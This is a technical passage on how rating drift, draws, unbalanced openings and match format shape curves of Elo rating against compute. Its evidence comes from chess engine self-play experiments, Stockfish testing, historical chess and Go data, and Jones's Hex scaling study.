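FIDE's 2024 correction could immediately bend a plot of ratings against log compute. Suppose five programs had earned FIDE ratings against humans of about their own strength, and these ratings rose by 200 points with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Compute | Rating before | Rating after | Gain over the previous program, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1600 | 1760 | – |
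| 10 | 1800 | 1880 | 120 |
| 100 | 2000 | 2000 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 2200 | 2200 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 2400 | 2400 | 200 |

The slope below 2000 drops from 200 to 120, while the slope above it stays the same. Every program plays as it did before, but the new curve makes compute look more useful once a program reaches 2000.

The old scale could equally well have bent the line. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute always gives the expected score of a 200-point lead. If the old ratings exaggerated gaps below 2000 as much as Sonas estimated, the old curve would have risen 333 points per tenfold increase below 2000 and 200 points above it. That would have looked like diminishing returns, and the correction would have straightened the line. Comparing the scores between neighbouring programs below 2000 with those above it would show which scale is distorted.

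### Computer lists tied to human ratings

Rating lists for chess programs have also been corrected. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) has rated programs since 1984 by playing them against one another. It set the overall level of the ratings using tournament games between programs and Swedish players.

The SSDF then had to lower the level of its ratings repeatedly. Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* lists six reductions of 3 to 70 points each between 1985 and 1989, and another of 100 points in 2000, for a total of at least 280 points. ChessBase's *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise* quotes the SSDF chairman, Thoralf Karlsson, as saying in 2000 that the exact relationship between SSDF and human ratings would probably never be known, because programs would never play enough games against people.

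The ratings of old chess computers show the effect of the last reduction. Pribut (1995), in *rec.games.chess.computer FAQ [2/3]*, reproduces the April 1995 list, and Sandin and Haworth (2020), in *The SSDF rating list, 2020-07, in memoriam Tony Hedlund*, give the July 2020 list.

| Program or machine | Games, 1995 | Games, 2020 | Rating, 1995 | Rating, 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MChess Pro 3.12 (33 MHz) | 208 | 208 | 2234 | 2128 | −106 |
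| Socrates 3 | 203 | 203 | 2148 | 2043 | −105 |
| Fidelity Mach III | 2,399 | 2,410 | 1994 | 1897 | −97 |
| Novag Ruby | 545 | 545 | 1878 | 1784 | −94 |

All four lost about 100 points, although they had played few or no further games. They lost slightly different amounts, probably because their opponents' ratings changed as more results came in. The gap between the highest and lowest of the four shrank only from 356 to 344 points, so a line drawn through either list would have nearly the same slope. But combining early ratings from the 1995 list with later ones from the 2020 list would understate the progress between them by about 100 points.

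Lowering every rating equally can't correct the gaps between them. Tomic (2000), in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, argued that SSDF rated the best programs too high and the worst too low compared with humans. He thought the programs had similar strengths and weaknesses, so a small advantage in calculation decided more games between them than it would against people. If he was right, ratings plotted against compute would rise more steeply on the SSDF scale than on a human one.

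Results against humans partly support him. In ChessBase's *Computers vs computers and humans*, Sonas reported that when the strongest programs led human opponents by more than 100 points, they fell increasingly short of their expected scores. However, human favourites also fall short against other humans, so this is weak evidence of a problem specific to computers. A contributor to the forum thread *Vintage .... Rating List Winboard from June 1999 (16:42)* suggested the opposite distortion in another computer list, CCRL. He estimated that a program rated 1900 on that list would rate no more than 1500 on a human scale, though partly because he could beat it by repeating earlier games.

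### Historical and controlled curves

A historical curve, like the one by Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso for computer chess, plots the ratings of programs from different years against the computing power they used. If the ratings come from lists published in those years, drift affects the curve. Even without drift, the curve combines gains from faster hardware with gains from better software.

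Suppose that a tenfold increase in compute adds 150 points to an unchanged program's rating, and that available compute grows tenfold every five years. Better software adds another 25 points a year, or 125 per tenfold increase in compute, so the historical slope is 275 points per tenfold increase. If the rating scale also deflates by 10 points a year, the slope falls to 225. The line is straight in each case because all three changes proceed at a steady pace, so its straightness can't show how much of the slope comes from compute.

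The figure of 25 points a year is realistic for some periods. ChessBase's *Fritz tops the computer lists again* (2002) quotes Karlsson as saying that several programs had gained 50 to 100 points in almost three years on the same hardware.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020) plots the top SSDF rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. The ratings rise fairly steadily, except for a jump in 2008 equal to about four years of normal progress. SSDF introduced faster computers and a much better program, Deep Rybka 3, at the same time.

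The 2020 list makes it possible to separate the two, because it rates the old and new versions together:

- Rybka 2.3.1 on the older computer had 2923 points.
- Deep Rybka 3 on the same computer had 3072.
- Deep Rybka 3 on the newer computer had 3194.

The new program therefore added 149 points and the new computer 122, each with a margin of error of roughly 40 points. The newer computer ran a 64-bit version of the program, so the 122 points may include some benefit from software.

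A controlled curve comes from running the same program with different amounts of compute. The program Wasp 2.01 appears in the 2020 list on three successively faster computers, with ratings of 2959, 3064 and 3152. The program is the same and all three ratings come from one list, so neither a new program nor drift can explain the rise.

Studies that store their programs and fit all the results together, such as Jones's work on Hex, are also free of drift. But if a researcher changes the training method along with the compute, the training curve mixes the effects of both, as historical curves do.

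## How draws and match format stretch or shrink the scale

Even without drift, a rating depends on how a game turns better play into points. In chess, a growing share of draws can flatten the curve of rating against compute, even if a program with more compute keeps the same advantage in games that aren't drawn.

Suppose a program plays a copy of itself that has half the compute, and wins three games for every one it loses. If a share D of the games are drawn, its expected score is 0.5 + 0.25 × (1 − D).

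| Draws | Wins | Losses | Expected score | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 25% | 0.750 | 191 |
| 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 0.625 | 89 |
| 90% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 0.525 | 17 |
| 98% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.505 | 3.5 |

If these rows were four successive doublings of compute, and each program played only its neighbours, the ratings would be 0, 191, 280, 297 and 300. The curve would look almost flat by the end, although the ratio of wins to losses never changed. The formula is still correct, because the last program scores only 50.5% against the one before it.

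Stockfish's FAQ gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. It calls this a convincing win for the first program, but the score of 58.5% corresponds to a gap of only 60 Elo points. Counting only the 21 decisive games would give a gap of 391.

Draws become more common as players improve. In *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, Glickman (2025) examined 19,453 international tournament games between players rated within 200 points of each other. Pairs with a higher average rating drew more often, even after he allowed for the difference between the two players. In Milvang's data, the draw rate rises from 22% at an average rating of 1800 to 40% at 2400. At those rates, a player who wins three games for every loss would be rated 143 points above the opponent at the lower level and 108 points above at the higher one. Glickman told the Harvard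 Gazette (2026) that systems which count a draw as half a win may produce "stagnant ratings", especially for elite players.

### The ceiling at perfect play

A perfect chess player never loses from a position that isn't already lost. Assume, as nearly everyone does, that chess is a draw with perfect play. If a program draws a share D of its games against a perfect player and loses the rest, it scores D/2, and its distance from the perfect player is

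gap = 400 × log10((2 − D)/D)

A program that draws 90% of these games and loses the rest is therefore only 35 points below the perfect player. Suppose that a program draws half its games against the perfect player and loses the other half, and that every tenfold increase in compute turns nine tenths of its losses into draws. Its distance from the perfect player falls from 191 points to 17 and then to 1.7, so the first tenfold increase gains about 173 points and the second about 16.

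This ceiling applies to a particular perfect player. Perfect play only requires preserving the draw, so a perfect player that also sets its opponents difficult problems might win more often and earn a higher rating.

Estimates of the ceiling rely on extrapolation. In the forum thread *Doubling of time control* (2016), Kai Laskos projected that at 3700 to 3800 on the CCRL list, the chess program Komodo would draw every game against itself and gain nothing from more time. Stockfish 15.1 later passed 4000 on some lists, but this doesn't refute the projection because those lists may not be comparable with CCRL's.

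Hex has no draws, so most of this compression doesn't affect its ratings. In chess, a player can often make several small mistakes and still draw. Hex ratings can keep spreading out as long as both players make decisive mistakes fairly often.

Near perfect play, however, the starting position decides most games. Suppose a program plays a perfect opponent equally often from the winning side and the losing side. It loses every game from the losing side and wins 90% of those from the winning side, so it scores 45%. That puts it 35 points below the perfect player, the same gap as for the chess program that draws 90% of its games. We should therefore expect Jones's Hex curves to flatten at the top, whatever their shape below that.

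### Models that treat a draw as a separate result

Statisticians have long had alternatives to counting a draw as half a win. Rao and Kupper proposed one in 1967. They assumed, as *A Bayesian Look at the Rao-Kupper Model for Paired Comparisons* (2013) explains, that a judge can't tell two items apart when the difference between them falls below a threshold. For games, this means that a player has to outperform the opponent by some margin to win. If S_A and S_B are the players' strengths, the formulas, also given in *The Rao-Kupper Model* (2023), are

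P(A wins) = S_A/(S_A + θ × S_B)

P(B wins) = S_B/(S_B + θ × S_A)

and the remaining games are draws. There are no draws when θ is 1, and equal players draw half their games when θ is 3.

BayesElo uses this model in rating units. If d is A's rating lead, and we leave out the program's adjustment for playing White,

P(A wins) = 1/(1 + 10^((drawelo − d)/400))

where drawelo is 400 × log10(θ). Testing software can estimate drawelo from the numbers of wins, losses and draws, as the code in Debian's *SPRT.cpp* does.

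Davidson's model of 1970 makes a different assumption. Wins for A, wins for B and draws occur in the proportions

S_A : S_B : ν × √(S_A × S_B)

Equal players draw a share ν/(2 + ν) of their games. The ratio of A's wins to B's wins is S_A/S_B for any value of ν, so draws don't affect the odds between them.

The models disagree most about games between unequal players. Suppose equal players draw half their games. If one player has 100 times the other's strength, a lead of 800 points, Rao and Kupper's model predicts draws in 2.6% of their games, while Davidson's predicts 16.5%. In the forum thread *Empirically 1 win + 1 loss ~ 2 draws*, contributors who compared the models on games between chess programs reported that Davidson's fitted clearly better. As the weaker player's chances shrank, draws fell roughly in proportion to the square root of its wins, as Davidson's formula implies, rather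 than to the wins themselves.

Neither model necessarily solves the problem of compression, because a fit normally uses one draw parameter for the whole pool. Suppose two pairs of programs play equally long matches. In each pair, the better program wins three games for every loss, but the weaker pair draws 50% of its games and the stronger pair draws 90%.

| Method | Gap with 50% draws | Gap with 90% draws |
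|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Elo | 89 | 17 |
| Rao and Kupper, shared draw parameter | 205 | 37 |
| Davidson, shared draw parameter | 328 | 67 |
| Davidson, separate draw parameters | 191 | 191 |

With a shared draw parameter, both models stretch the whole scale but leave the second gap about a fifth as large as the first. In Davidson's model, this is because the best fit still makes each player's expected points equal their actual points, so the ratings depend on the scores of 0.625 and 0.525 much as ordinary ratings do. In effect, the shared parameter only replaces one link function with another, so a compute curve that flattened because of draws would still flatten.

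Separate parameters make the gaps equal again, but only because Davidson's model then rates each match by its ratio of wins to losses. Rao and Kupper's model would give gaps of 125 and 100 points with separate parameters, so the choice of model still affects the shape of the curve.

There is good evidence that chess players do not share a single draw parameter. In *Extended Use of Paired Comparison Models, with Application to Chess Rankings*, Joe (1990) studied 64 leading players since 1800 and found that Davidson's model fitted poorly because some players drew far more often than others. *Drawn Games and Tied Pools* (2025) recommends estimating strengths first and then holding them fixed while estimating the draw parameter. If the first step counts draws as half-wins, it produces the ordinary compressed ratings, and the second step would predict the number of draws better without making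 the rating gaps more even.

Glickman's model lets the draw rate depend on the players' strength. It replaces Davidson's draw term with one proportional to (S_A × S_B)^((1 + β)/2), which gives Davidson's model when β is 0 and more draws between strong players when β is positive. The odds of a win against a loss still depend only on the two strengths. The full model also allows White's advantage to grow with strength.

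If each doubling of compute keeps the same ratio of wins to losses, and draws increase exactly as this model assumes, the model's ratings will rise by a constant amount per doubling. But the fit then counts a draw as (1 + β)/2 of a win, so when β is positive, a match full of draws is evidence that both players are strong. That is sensible in human chess, where Glickman fitted the model to the US Open tournaments of 2006 to 2019. It could be wrong for a new family of programs, because two programs can also draw often by playing cautiously.

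### Measuring the lead against the noise

Stockfish's developers have a more practical problem than the shape of a curve. They need to know whether a small change to the program makes it stronger, and when most games are drawn, the improvement is a tiny fraction of a point per game. However, draws also reduce the random variation in the score. Normalized Elo compares the two:

normalized gap = (score − 0.5)/σ

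Here σ is the standard deviation of the points from one game. In some versions, testers multiply the result by a constant to make it look like an Elo rating.

If the stronger player wins three games for every loss, the normalized Elo gap is 0.577 without draws, 0.378 with 50% draws, 0.160 with 90% and 0.071 with 98%. Between no draws and 98% draws, it falls by a factor of 8, while the ordinary Elo gap falls by a factor of 55. Normalized Elo therefore reduces the compression caused by draws, but it doesn't restore a constant gain per doubling of compute.

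Normalized Elo is meant to show how many games a test needs, which is proportional to 1 divided by the square of the normalized gap. At 98% draws, the program in the example needs about 66 times as many games as it would without draws to show with the same confidence that it is stronger. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, setting the limits of a test in normalized Elo makes its expected length independent of the draw rate and the choice of openings.

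Normalized gaps don't add up over long distances. In *Problem with Normalized ELO for large ELO span*, Laskos had six chess programs play 105,000 games with a fixed amount of search per move. Going down the ranking, the gaps between four of the programs were 0.55, 1.85 and 1.76, which sum to about 4.2, but the direct match between the strongest and weakest of the four gave a gap of 10.10. When one program wins nearly every game, the standard deviation of the results, σ, becomes very small, and dividing by it makes the normalized gap very large.

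For three programs of nearly equal strength, the gaps did add up within the margin of error. In the larger set of games, ordinary Elo gaps also added up well across about 1,400 points. A researcher could use normalized Elo to measure each doubling of compute separately, but a compute curve built from both close and lopsided matches would depend heavily on the proportion of each.

### Counting only wins and losses

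The simplest way to remove the effect of draws is to ignore them:

gap = 400 × log10(wins/losses)

The constant ratio of 3 to 1 then gives 191 points at every draw rate. Blass (2021) points out in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* that this is equivalent to making players replay a drawn game until somebody wins. In the same discussion, Larry Kaufman, a developer of Komodo, calls these ratings "WILO" and reports that they don't contract when programs have more time.

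The best direct evidence comes from Adam Hair's tests of the chess program Gaviota, posted in *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*. As the search grew from 2,000 to 128,000 positions per move, the gain per doubling fell from 194 to 124 points with draws counted, but only from 265 to 245 without them. These figures imply that draws roughly doubled, from about 21% to 44% of games. Most of the apparent decline therefore came from draws, although the rest could be real.

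Discarding draws makes the estimated gap less precise. In 1,000 games with 98% draws, the program in the example would win about 15 and lose about 5. The resulting gap of 191 points has a standard error of about 90 because it is based on only 20 games. One more loss would reduce the gap by 32 points.

Ignoring draws also discards information about skill. A weak program that learns to draw with a strong one has clearly improved, but its rating won't change unless its ratio of wins to losses rises. A rating from wins and losses may also be of little use to a tournament organiser, because the same 191-point lead can mean 75% of the points or 50.5%, depending on how many games are drawn.

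### Openings that favour one side

Engine testers can also reduce draws by starting games from positions in which one side has an advantage. They use each opening twice, with the colours reversed the second time, so both programs get the better side once. The stronger program can then win from the better side and hold a draw from the worse one.

Stefan Pohl has made several widely used collections of such openings from human games. For *Unbalanced Human Openings 2024*, he took games between players rated at least 2200, cut them off after six or eight moves, and had Komodo Dragon evaluate the final positions. He kept those where White's advantage fell within a narrow range. Stockfish's test system switched to one of his earlier collections in August 2021. In *New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework*, Pohl (2021) expected the switch to cut draws from about 90% to about 50%.

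The next table shows how the gap between the same two programs changed when only the openings changed. The Stockfish 14.1 results come from Pohl's *UHO 2022 Openings released*. White's advantage is measured in pawns by the version of Komodo Dragon used for each collection, and the two versions give somewhat different values. The last column applies the formula for wins and losses to the published results.

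| Match | White's advantage | Draws | Elo gap | Gap from wins and losses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16 v Torch 1 | Balanced | 92% | 15 | 202 |
| Stockfish 16 v Torch 1 | 0.85–0.94 | 57% | 85 | 217 |
| Stockfish 16 v Torch 1 | 1.05–1.14 | 33% | 67 | 101 |
| Stockfish 14.1 v Komodo Dragon 2.6 | Balanced (average of four sets) | 90% | 26 | 359 |
| Stockfish 14.1 v Komodo Dragon 2.6 | 1.10–1.19 | 54% | 96 | 232 |
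| Stockfish 14.1 v Komodo Dragon 2.6 | 1.50–1.59 | 27% | 65 | 89 |

Moderately unbalanced openings made the Elo gap several times wider. When the advantage was too large, the gap narrowed again, because both programs could win with White and more pairs of games ended with one win each. Pohl recommends aiming for a draw rate of about 45% to 60%.

The last column changes even more. For the second pair of programs, the gap calculated from wins and losses alone falls from 359 to 89 points, although the programs are the same. Ignoring draws removes the effect of half-points on a rating, but not the effect of openings that give each program an almost certain win in turn.

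BayesElo's model explains why a moderate opening advantage works best. If the opening is worth as many rating points to White as drawelo, the model's draw parameter, White should win half the games between equal players, and most of the rest should be draws. One program then plays for a win and the other for a draw, as Michel Van den Bergh notes in *Drawkiller Openings Project* (2018). If equal players draw 90% of games from balanced openings, the model predicts that these unbalanced openings will widen small Elo gaps by a factor of about 2.7. The factor was about 3.7 in Pohl's second match, so the model understates the effect there.

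In practice, the openings in a set never all sit exactly on the boundary between a win and a draw. In *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions*, PavelChess matched Stockfish against a copy with half the search. The full version won 416 games, lost 122 and drew 462, which gives it a lead of 105 Elo points, or 213 if draws are ignored. But PavelChess judged that about a quarter of the openings were too lopsided for the extra search to win the pair of games. In *COMPLETED*, Modern Times ran a tournament with one of Pohl's opening sets. White won 303 games and Black won one, and 58% of the games were draws, compared with about 93% in the original event.

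Stockfish's developers have another measure, which uses the result of each pair of games. *Useful data*, a page from their documentation, defines it as

game-pair gap = 100 × log10((2 × P2 + P1.5)/(2 × P0 + P0.5))

P2 is the number of pairs in which the program scored two points, P1.5 the number in which it scored one and a half, and so on. Level pairs don't count, whether from two draws or a win for each side. The multiplier of 100 makes these points a different unit from ordinary Elo points.

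In a match between Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 14 with about a minute per side, the Elo gap was 72 with balanced openings and 164 with unbalanced ones, while the game-pair gap was 205 and 221. With about ten seconds per side, the Elo gap was 108 and 165, and the game-pair gap was 155 and 185. The game-pair gap depends much less on the openings, though at the shorter time limit they still change it by a substantial 30 points.

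Measuring in game-pair units doesn't always make the gain per doubling constant. When testers gave Stockfish 14 more time in the longer match, its first two doublings from balanced openings were worth 26 Elo points each and the third 12. In game-pair units, the gains were 52 and 53. But with unbalanced openings the game-pair gain fell from 61 to 48, so the apparently constant gain may be partly due to luck or to the particular set of openings.

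Unbalanced openings don't always stretch the ordinary scale, either. In very fast games, with five seconds per side plus a small increment, the distance from Stockfish 7 to Stockfish 15 was 628 points on an unbalanced set of openings, but 661 and 555 on two ordinary sets. Weaker and faster play may produce enough decisive games without help from the openings. The two ordinary sets differed by nearly a fifth, and the slope of a line plotted against log compute would differ by the same proportion.

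Kaufman warns in *Unbalanced Human Openings V2.00 released* (2021) that in a pool that mixes both kinds of openings, a new top program will get a higher rating if more of its games start from unbalanced positions. If researchers used unbalanced openings only for their strongest programs, where draws are most common, they could straighten or even steepen the top of a curve without any change in how the programs play.

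### Longer matches make wider gaps

Ratings can also spread out because the unit being rated contains more than one game. Suppose draws are impossible and a player wins each game with probability 0.60, independently of the others. Rating every game separately puts the player 70 points ahead. To win a best-of-three match, the player has to win two games, which happens with probability

p² × (3 − 2p) = 0.36 × 1.8 = 0.648

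If the system rates whole matches, the lead is therefore 106 points. It grows to 133 for a best-of-five match and 156 for a best-of-seven. Luck averages out more over a longer match, so the better player wins more often without playing any better.

Rating best-of-three matches instead of single games can make a compute curve steeper while keeping it straight. If a player with twice the compute of its opponent always scores two thirds in single games, the gain per doubling is 120 points when games are rated and 182 when matches are rated. The slope rises from 400 to 606 points per tenfold increase in compute.

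The stretch grows with the rating gap. A best-of-three match multiplies small gaps by about 1.5, but a 382-point lead, which gives a 90% chance of winning a game, becomes a 616-point lead, 1.6 times as large. The factor approaches 2 for still larger gaps. If the game results follow the logistic curve, the match results can't all follow it too. A line fitted to lopsided matches would therefore bend upwards.

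Together, draws and match length can change the slope by more than most of the differences between games in the published studies. Suppose a program draws 90% of its games against a copy with half the compute and wins three times as often as it loses. If that holds at every level of compute, ordinary ratings calculated from these games rise 58 points per tenfold increase in compute. If the players replay every drawn game until somebody wins, the slope is 634 points, and if they play best-of-three matches under that rule, it is 973. All three slopes correctly describe the same programs, so a slope can't be interpreted without knowing the format. A steeper line for Hex than for chess therefore doesn't by itself show that compute improves play faster in Hex.

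## What measured curves of Elo against compute look like

Chess researchers began comparing playing strength with computing power in 1978. Gillogly drew a "technology curve" with machine power on a logarithmic axis, and Newborn compared the tournament results of different programs with the number of positions each searched in three minutes. When the programs differ, better software could explain part of any rise in strength. A cleaner experiment keeps the software the same by having a program play copies of itself that get less compute. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, traces such tests back to Ken Thompson and his program Belle, the computer chess champion of the early 1980s.

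### Looking one move further ahead

In 1982 Thompson ran 20-game matches between versions of Belle whose search depths differed by one ply (one move by one player), from three plies up to eight. Each additional ply added 246 Elo points on average, with no sign that the gain declined with depth. A second experiment with Joe Condon, from four to nine plies, found a gain of 217 points per ply and a faint hint of a decline after the sixth.

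Search depth is only a proxy for compute. Each extra ply multiplies the number of positions a program examines, and if that factor is constant, a constant Elo gain per ply gives a straight line against log compute. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, and the standard way of skipping irrelevant lines of play cuts the factor to about six at best. The last column of the table uses six for the experiments on depth, so those slopes are rough. The other columns come from Heinz's survey.

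| Year | Program | What varied | Games per match | Average Elo gain | Points per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Belle | 3–8 plies | 20 | 246 per ply | 320 |
| 1983 | Belle | 4–9 plies | 20 | 217 per ply | 280 |
| 1988 | TechMate | Thinking time | 32–1,367 | 156 per doubling | 520 |
| 1990 | Hitech | 4–9 plies | 16 | 195 per ply | 250 |
| 1990 | Lotech | 4–9 plies | 16 | 232 per ply | 300 |
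| 1994 | Zugzwang | Speed | 50 | 109 per doubling | 360 |
| 1996 | Phoenix | 3–9 plies | 20 | 228 per ply | 290 |
| 1997 | The Turk | 3–9 plies | 80 | 200 per ply | 260 |

The depth experiments cover about four powers of ten in compute. Zugzwang's nine doublings cover 2.7, and its gains did not decline. The Turk's scores improved from the sixth ply onwards.

Extra plies brought shrinking benefits in Othello and checkers, but a chess program still scored roughly 80% against a copy that searched one ply less. Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) found this puzzling. In *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, they argued that chess had diminishing returns too, but that self-play concealed them. Chess programs made many errors and played long games, so the deeper version had many chances to profit from a small advantage.

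Heinz's simpler objection was that nobody had played enough games to tell. If one side scores 75% in a 20-game match without draws, the standard error of the rating gap is about 90 points. With 80 games it is still about 45. A gain that fell from 250 points at the start of the curve to 150 at the end would usually have escaped notice in the 20-game matches. Heinz estimated that a convincing test needed at least 1,000 games per match.

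### The bend in Fritz's curve

Heinz ran that test with Fritz 6, a commercial program that others could buy to repeat it. Versions limited to between 5 and 12 plies each played the version one ply shallower, using every opening twice with the colours reversed. Haworth's *Self-play* (2002) gives the results after 3,000 games in each match. The last column below applies the formula for wins and losses to those results.

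| Depth of the stronger version | Wins | Draws | Losses | Elo gain | Gain from wins and losses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,686 | 915 | 399 | 159 | 250 |
| 7 | 1,643 | 1,066 | 291 | 169 | 301 |
| 8 | 1,457 | 1,212 | 331 | 137 | 257 |
| 9 | 1,433 | 1,235 | 332 | 134 | 254 |
| 10 | 1,252 | 1,451 | 297 | 115 | 250 |
| 11 | 1,124 | 1,525 | 351 | 92 | 202 |
| 12 | 1,059 | 1,592 | 349 | 84 | 193 |

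The gain per ply fell by about half. If each ply multiplied Fritz's compute by four, the experiment covered about a 10,000-fold range of compute, and the slope fell from roughly 260 to 140 points per tenfold increase.

To test whether the decline could be luck, Heinz calculated a range of plausible values for the advantage in each match. No single value lay in all the ranges, which ruled out constant returns with 95% confidence. Haworth showed that the evidence was stronger. Heinz had allowed for the worst-case errors in two matches occurring together, although independent errors partly cancel. He had also treated two draws as a win and a loss, which exaggerates the role of luck. After correcting both problems, Haworth was more than 99.9% confident of a decline, whether he compared the even depths with one another or the odd ones.

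Draws rose from 31% to 53% of games, which accounts for part of the bend. Without them the gain falls only from 250 to 193 points, but that drop of 57 points is still about four times its standard error, so draws can't explain all of the bend. Apart from the high value at seven plies, the gain without draws stays near 250 up to the tenth ply and then falls, so the curve looks more like a straight line with a late bend than one that flattens steadily. Some of the late bend could come from the horizontal axis. If Fritz skipped a larger share of lines in its deeper searches, each of the last plies would have multiplied compute by less than four.

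### Modern engines with more time

Later testers mostly varied thinking time, which avoids the conversion from plies. In the forum thread *Elo points gain from doubling time*, Laskos fitted results for the chess program Komodo 5 with a simple rule. If t is the number of seconds per move, then

gain from doubling the time = 107 × t^(−0.20)

By Laskos's rule of thumb, the first doubling, from one second per move to two, adds 107 Elo points, and each later doubling adds 87% as much as the one before. At three minutes per move, a doubling adds about 40 points. If the rule held forever, all the doublings after the first second would add up to about 820 points, a ceiling Laskos offered as speculation.

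The common estimate of the Elo gained from each doubling of hardware speed also fell. *The New Chess World Champion*, written almost 18 years after Deep Blue's victory, reports that the estimate was once 50 points and was by then closer to 30. rebel13.nl describes the same pattern of shrinking gains in self-play by Stockfish 9.

Stockfish's developers measure the effect of speed much more precisely, because they need to know whether a 1% speed-up is worth making. According to *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games at fishtest* (2023), which reproduces their data, a 1% speed-up gains 2.10 Elo points when each side has 10 seconds plus a tenth of a second per move. With six times as much time, it gains 1.43. About 70 successive 1% speed-ups double the speed, so these figures correspond to about 146 and 100 points per doubling, or slopes of about 490 and 330 points per tenfold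 increase. The slope is therefore about a third lower with six times as much time.

Another set of their measurements allows a rough check on the second figure. Chess players who use Stockfish for analysis can set it to report several good moves instead of one, which leaves less computation for the best move. If Stockfish divided its computation equally among N moves, its rating would fall by 100 points with every doubling of N.

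| Moves followed | Measured loss | Loss predicted from the 1% speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97 | 100 |
| 3 | 157 | 158 |
| 4 | 199 | 199 |
| 5 | 235 | 231 |

The agreement is surprisingly close, since searches for different moves share some work and the effort won't divide exactly. It suggests that Stockfish's curve is nearly straight over this range, though that is only a factor of five.

The Elo gain also depends on how a program gets its extra compute. In the same data, Stockfish on eight processor threads beat Stockfish on one thread by 327 points, but lost by 66 to one thread with eight times the time. If those gaps can be added, each doubling of time adds about 131 points and each doubling of threads about 109. The loss can be much smaller with only two threads. In the discussion thread *Stockfish 8*, a version with two threads and half the time scored 49% over 3,000 games against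 one thread with the full time, a difference of about 6 Elo points.

The most recent ratings show that longer time limits compress the scale for the best engines. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates successive versions of Stockfish at short, long and very long time limits. From version 9 in 2018 to version 18 in January 2026, the rating rose by 470 points at the short limit, 338 at the long one and 268 at the very long one. The three lists may have different zeros, but this doesn't affect the gains. If the lists use the same unit, going from the short limit to the very long one is worth about 200 points less to version 18 than to version 9. Draws probably explain much of this, as they did when testers doubled the search of the program Gaviota.

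### Six decades of chess and Go programs

Self-play experiments rarely cover more than four or five powers of ten of compute. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) covers a wider range by using historical data. Its chess data run from Alex Bernstein's 1957 program to Komodo 13.1 in 2019, a period over which the computing power programs used grew by a factor of about 10^8. The data come from games against humans up to 2006, and after that from the World Computer Chess Championship, where programs play each other.

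| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the fit | 31 | 104 |
| Measure of compute | Positions per second | Operations per second |
| Slope per tenfold increase | 242 (standard error 16) | 246 (standard error 24) |
| Share of variation explained (R²) | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Typical scatter around the line | 180 points | 396 points |

The chess slope is fairly close to the 200 points per tenfold increase in speed that Deep Blue's designers used when they planned their hardware. Software improved as machines got faster, so neither historical slope shows the effect of compute alone.

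The near-identical slopes for chess and Go are probably a coincidence. For Go, Thompson and colleagues worked out each program's rank from its human opponent's rank and the number of handicap stones, then converted ranks to points with the European Go Federation's scale. A point on that scale need not mean the same odds as a point in chess. The horizontal axes differ too, since examining one position takes far more arithmetic in some chess programs than in others. The range of compute in Go is also uncertain, because Thompson and colleagues report growth since 1990 of a hundred billion times in one passage and 390 million times in another. The second figure fits better with the growth rate they report, roughly a doubling every year.

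With so much scatter, a large bend could go unnoticed. Suppose the true slope in chess fell steadily from 350 points per tenfold increase in compute among the weakest programs to 135 among the strongest. With 31 programs spread evenly over eight powers of ten and a scatter of 180 points, a standard test for curvature would detect the bend only about half the time. A straight line fitted to the data would still have a slope near 242 and a small standard error.

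Thompson and colleagues also fitted a power law, in which each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the rating by about 1.12. That would add 180 points to a program rated 1500 and 370 to one rated 3000, so the curve bends upwards. Its R² is 0.80 for chess and 0.63 for Go. These values aren't comparable with those in the table, because they measure variation in the logarithm of the rating instead of the rating itself, so they don't show that the straight line fits better in chess and the power law in Go. A power law in Elo is also hard to interpret, because how well it fits depends on the arbitrary zero of the scale.

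### Hex from random to perfect play

Jones avoided most of these problems by training all the players with one method. He trained about 200 neural networks on seven sizes of Hex board, from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved 2,800 versions of them during training. He then fitted curves to the best ratings on all the boards at once. Each curve is flat at the level of random play, rises in a straight line, and flattens again at perfect play. The straight parts all have the same slope, about 510 points per tenfold increase in training compute, but each step up in board size requires seven times as much compute for perfect play.

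The straight part is shorter than the full range of compute suggests. The table gives its length as the fitted Elo distance between random and perfect play, divided by the slope.

| Board | From random to perfect play | Powers of ten in the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 240 points | 0.5 |
| 5×5 | 780 | 1.5 |
| 7×7 | 1,320 | 2.6 |
| 9×9 | 1,860 | 3.6 |

(The text of the paper says that this distance grows by 500 points with each board size, but the fitted value is 270. The distance of about 2,000 points that Jones reports for the 9×9 board agrees with the fitted value.)

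The curves flatten at the top because the best networks broke even with MoHex, a perfect player, and could not improve further. On a 3×3 board, a network goes from random to perfect play with less than a fourfold increase in compute. A researcher who studied only the smallest boards would see two plateaus joined by a ramp so short that it would be hard to tell whether it was straight.

Jones's remark that twice the compute wins about two thirds of games is a loose rounding. At 510 points per tenfold increase in compute, twice the compute wins 71% of games, and 1.7 times is enough to win two thirds. If twice the compute won exactly two thirds, the slope would be 400, as in the contest of random numbers. The gap between 71% and two thirds is larger than the noise, since the standard error of a score is about 1.5 percentage points with 1,024 games per pair. Over the whole rise on the 9×9 board,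 the two slopes predict gains that differ by 400 points. Jones's slope is therefore close to that of the random-number contest, but the ratings don't support an exact match.

A single straight line didn't fit Jones's data because of the plateaus. A smooth S-shaped curve, which is steepest in the middle and bends everywhere else, fitted as well as the three straight pieces. Jones chose the pieces because their parameters are easier to interpret, though he thought the smooth curve might describe the phenomenon better. The best-known straight line in this literature is therefore partly a result of how he chose to describe the data.

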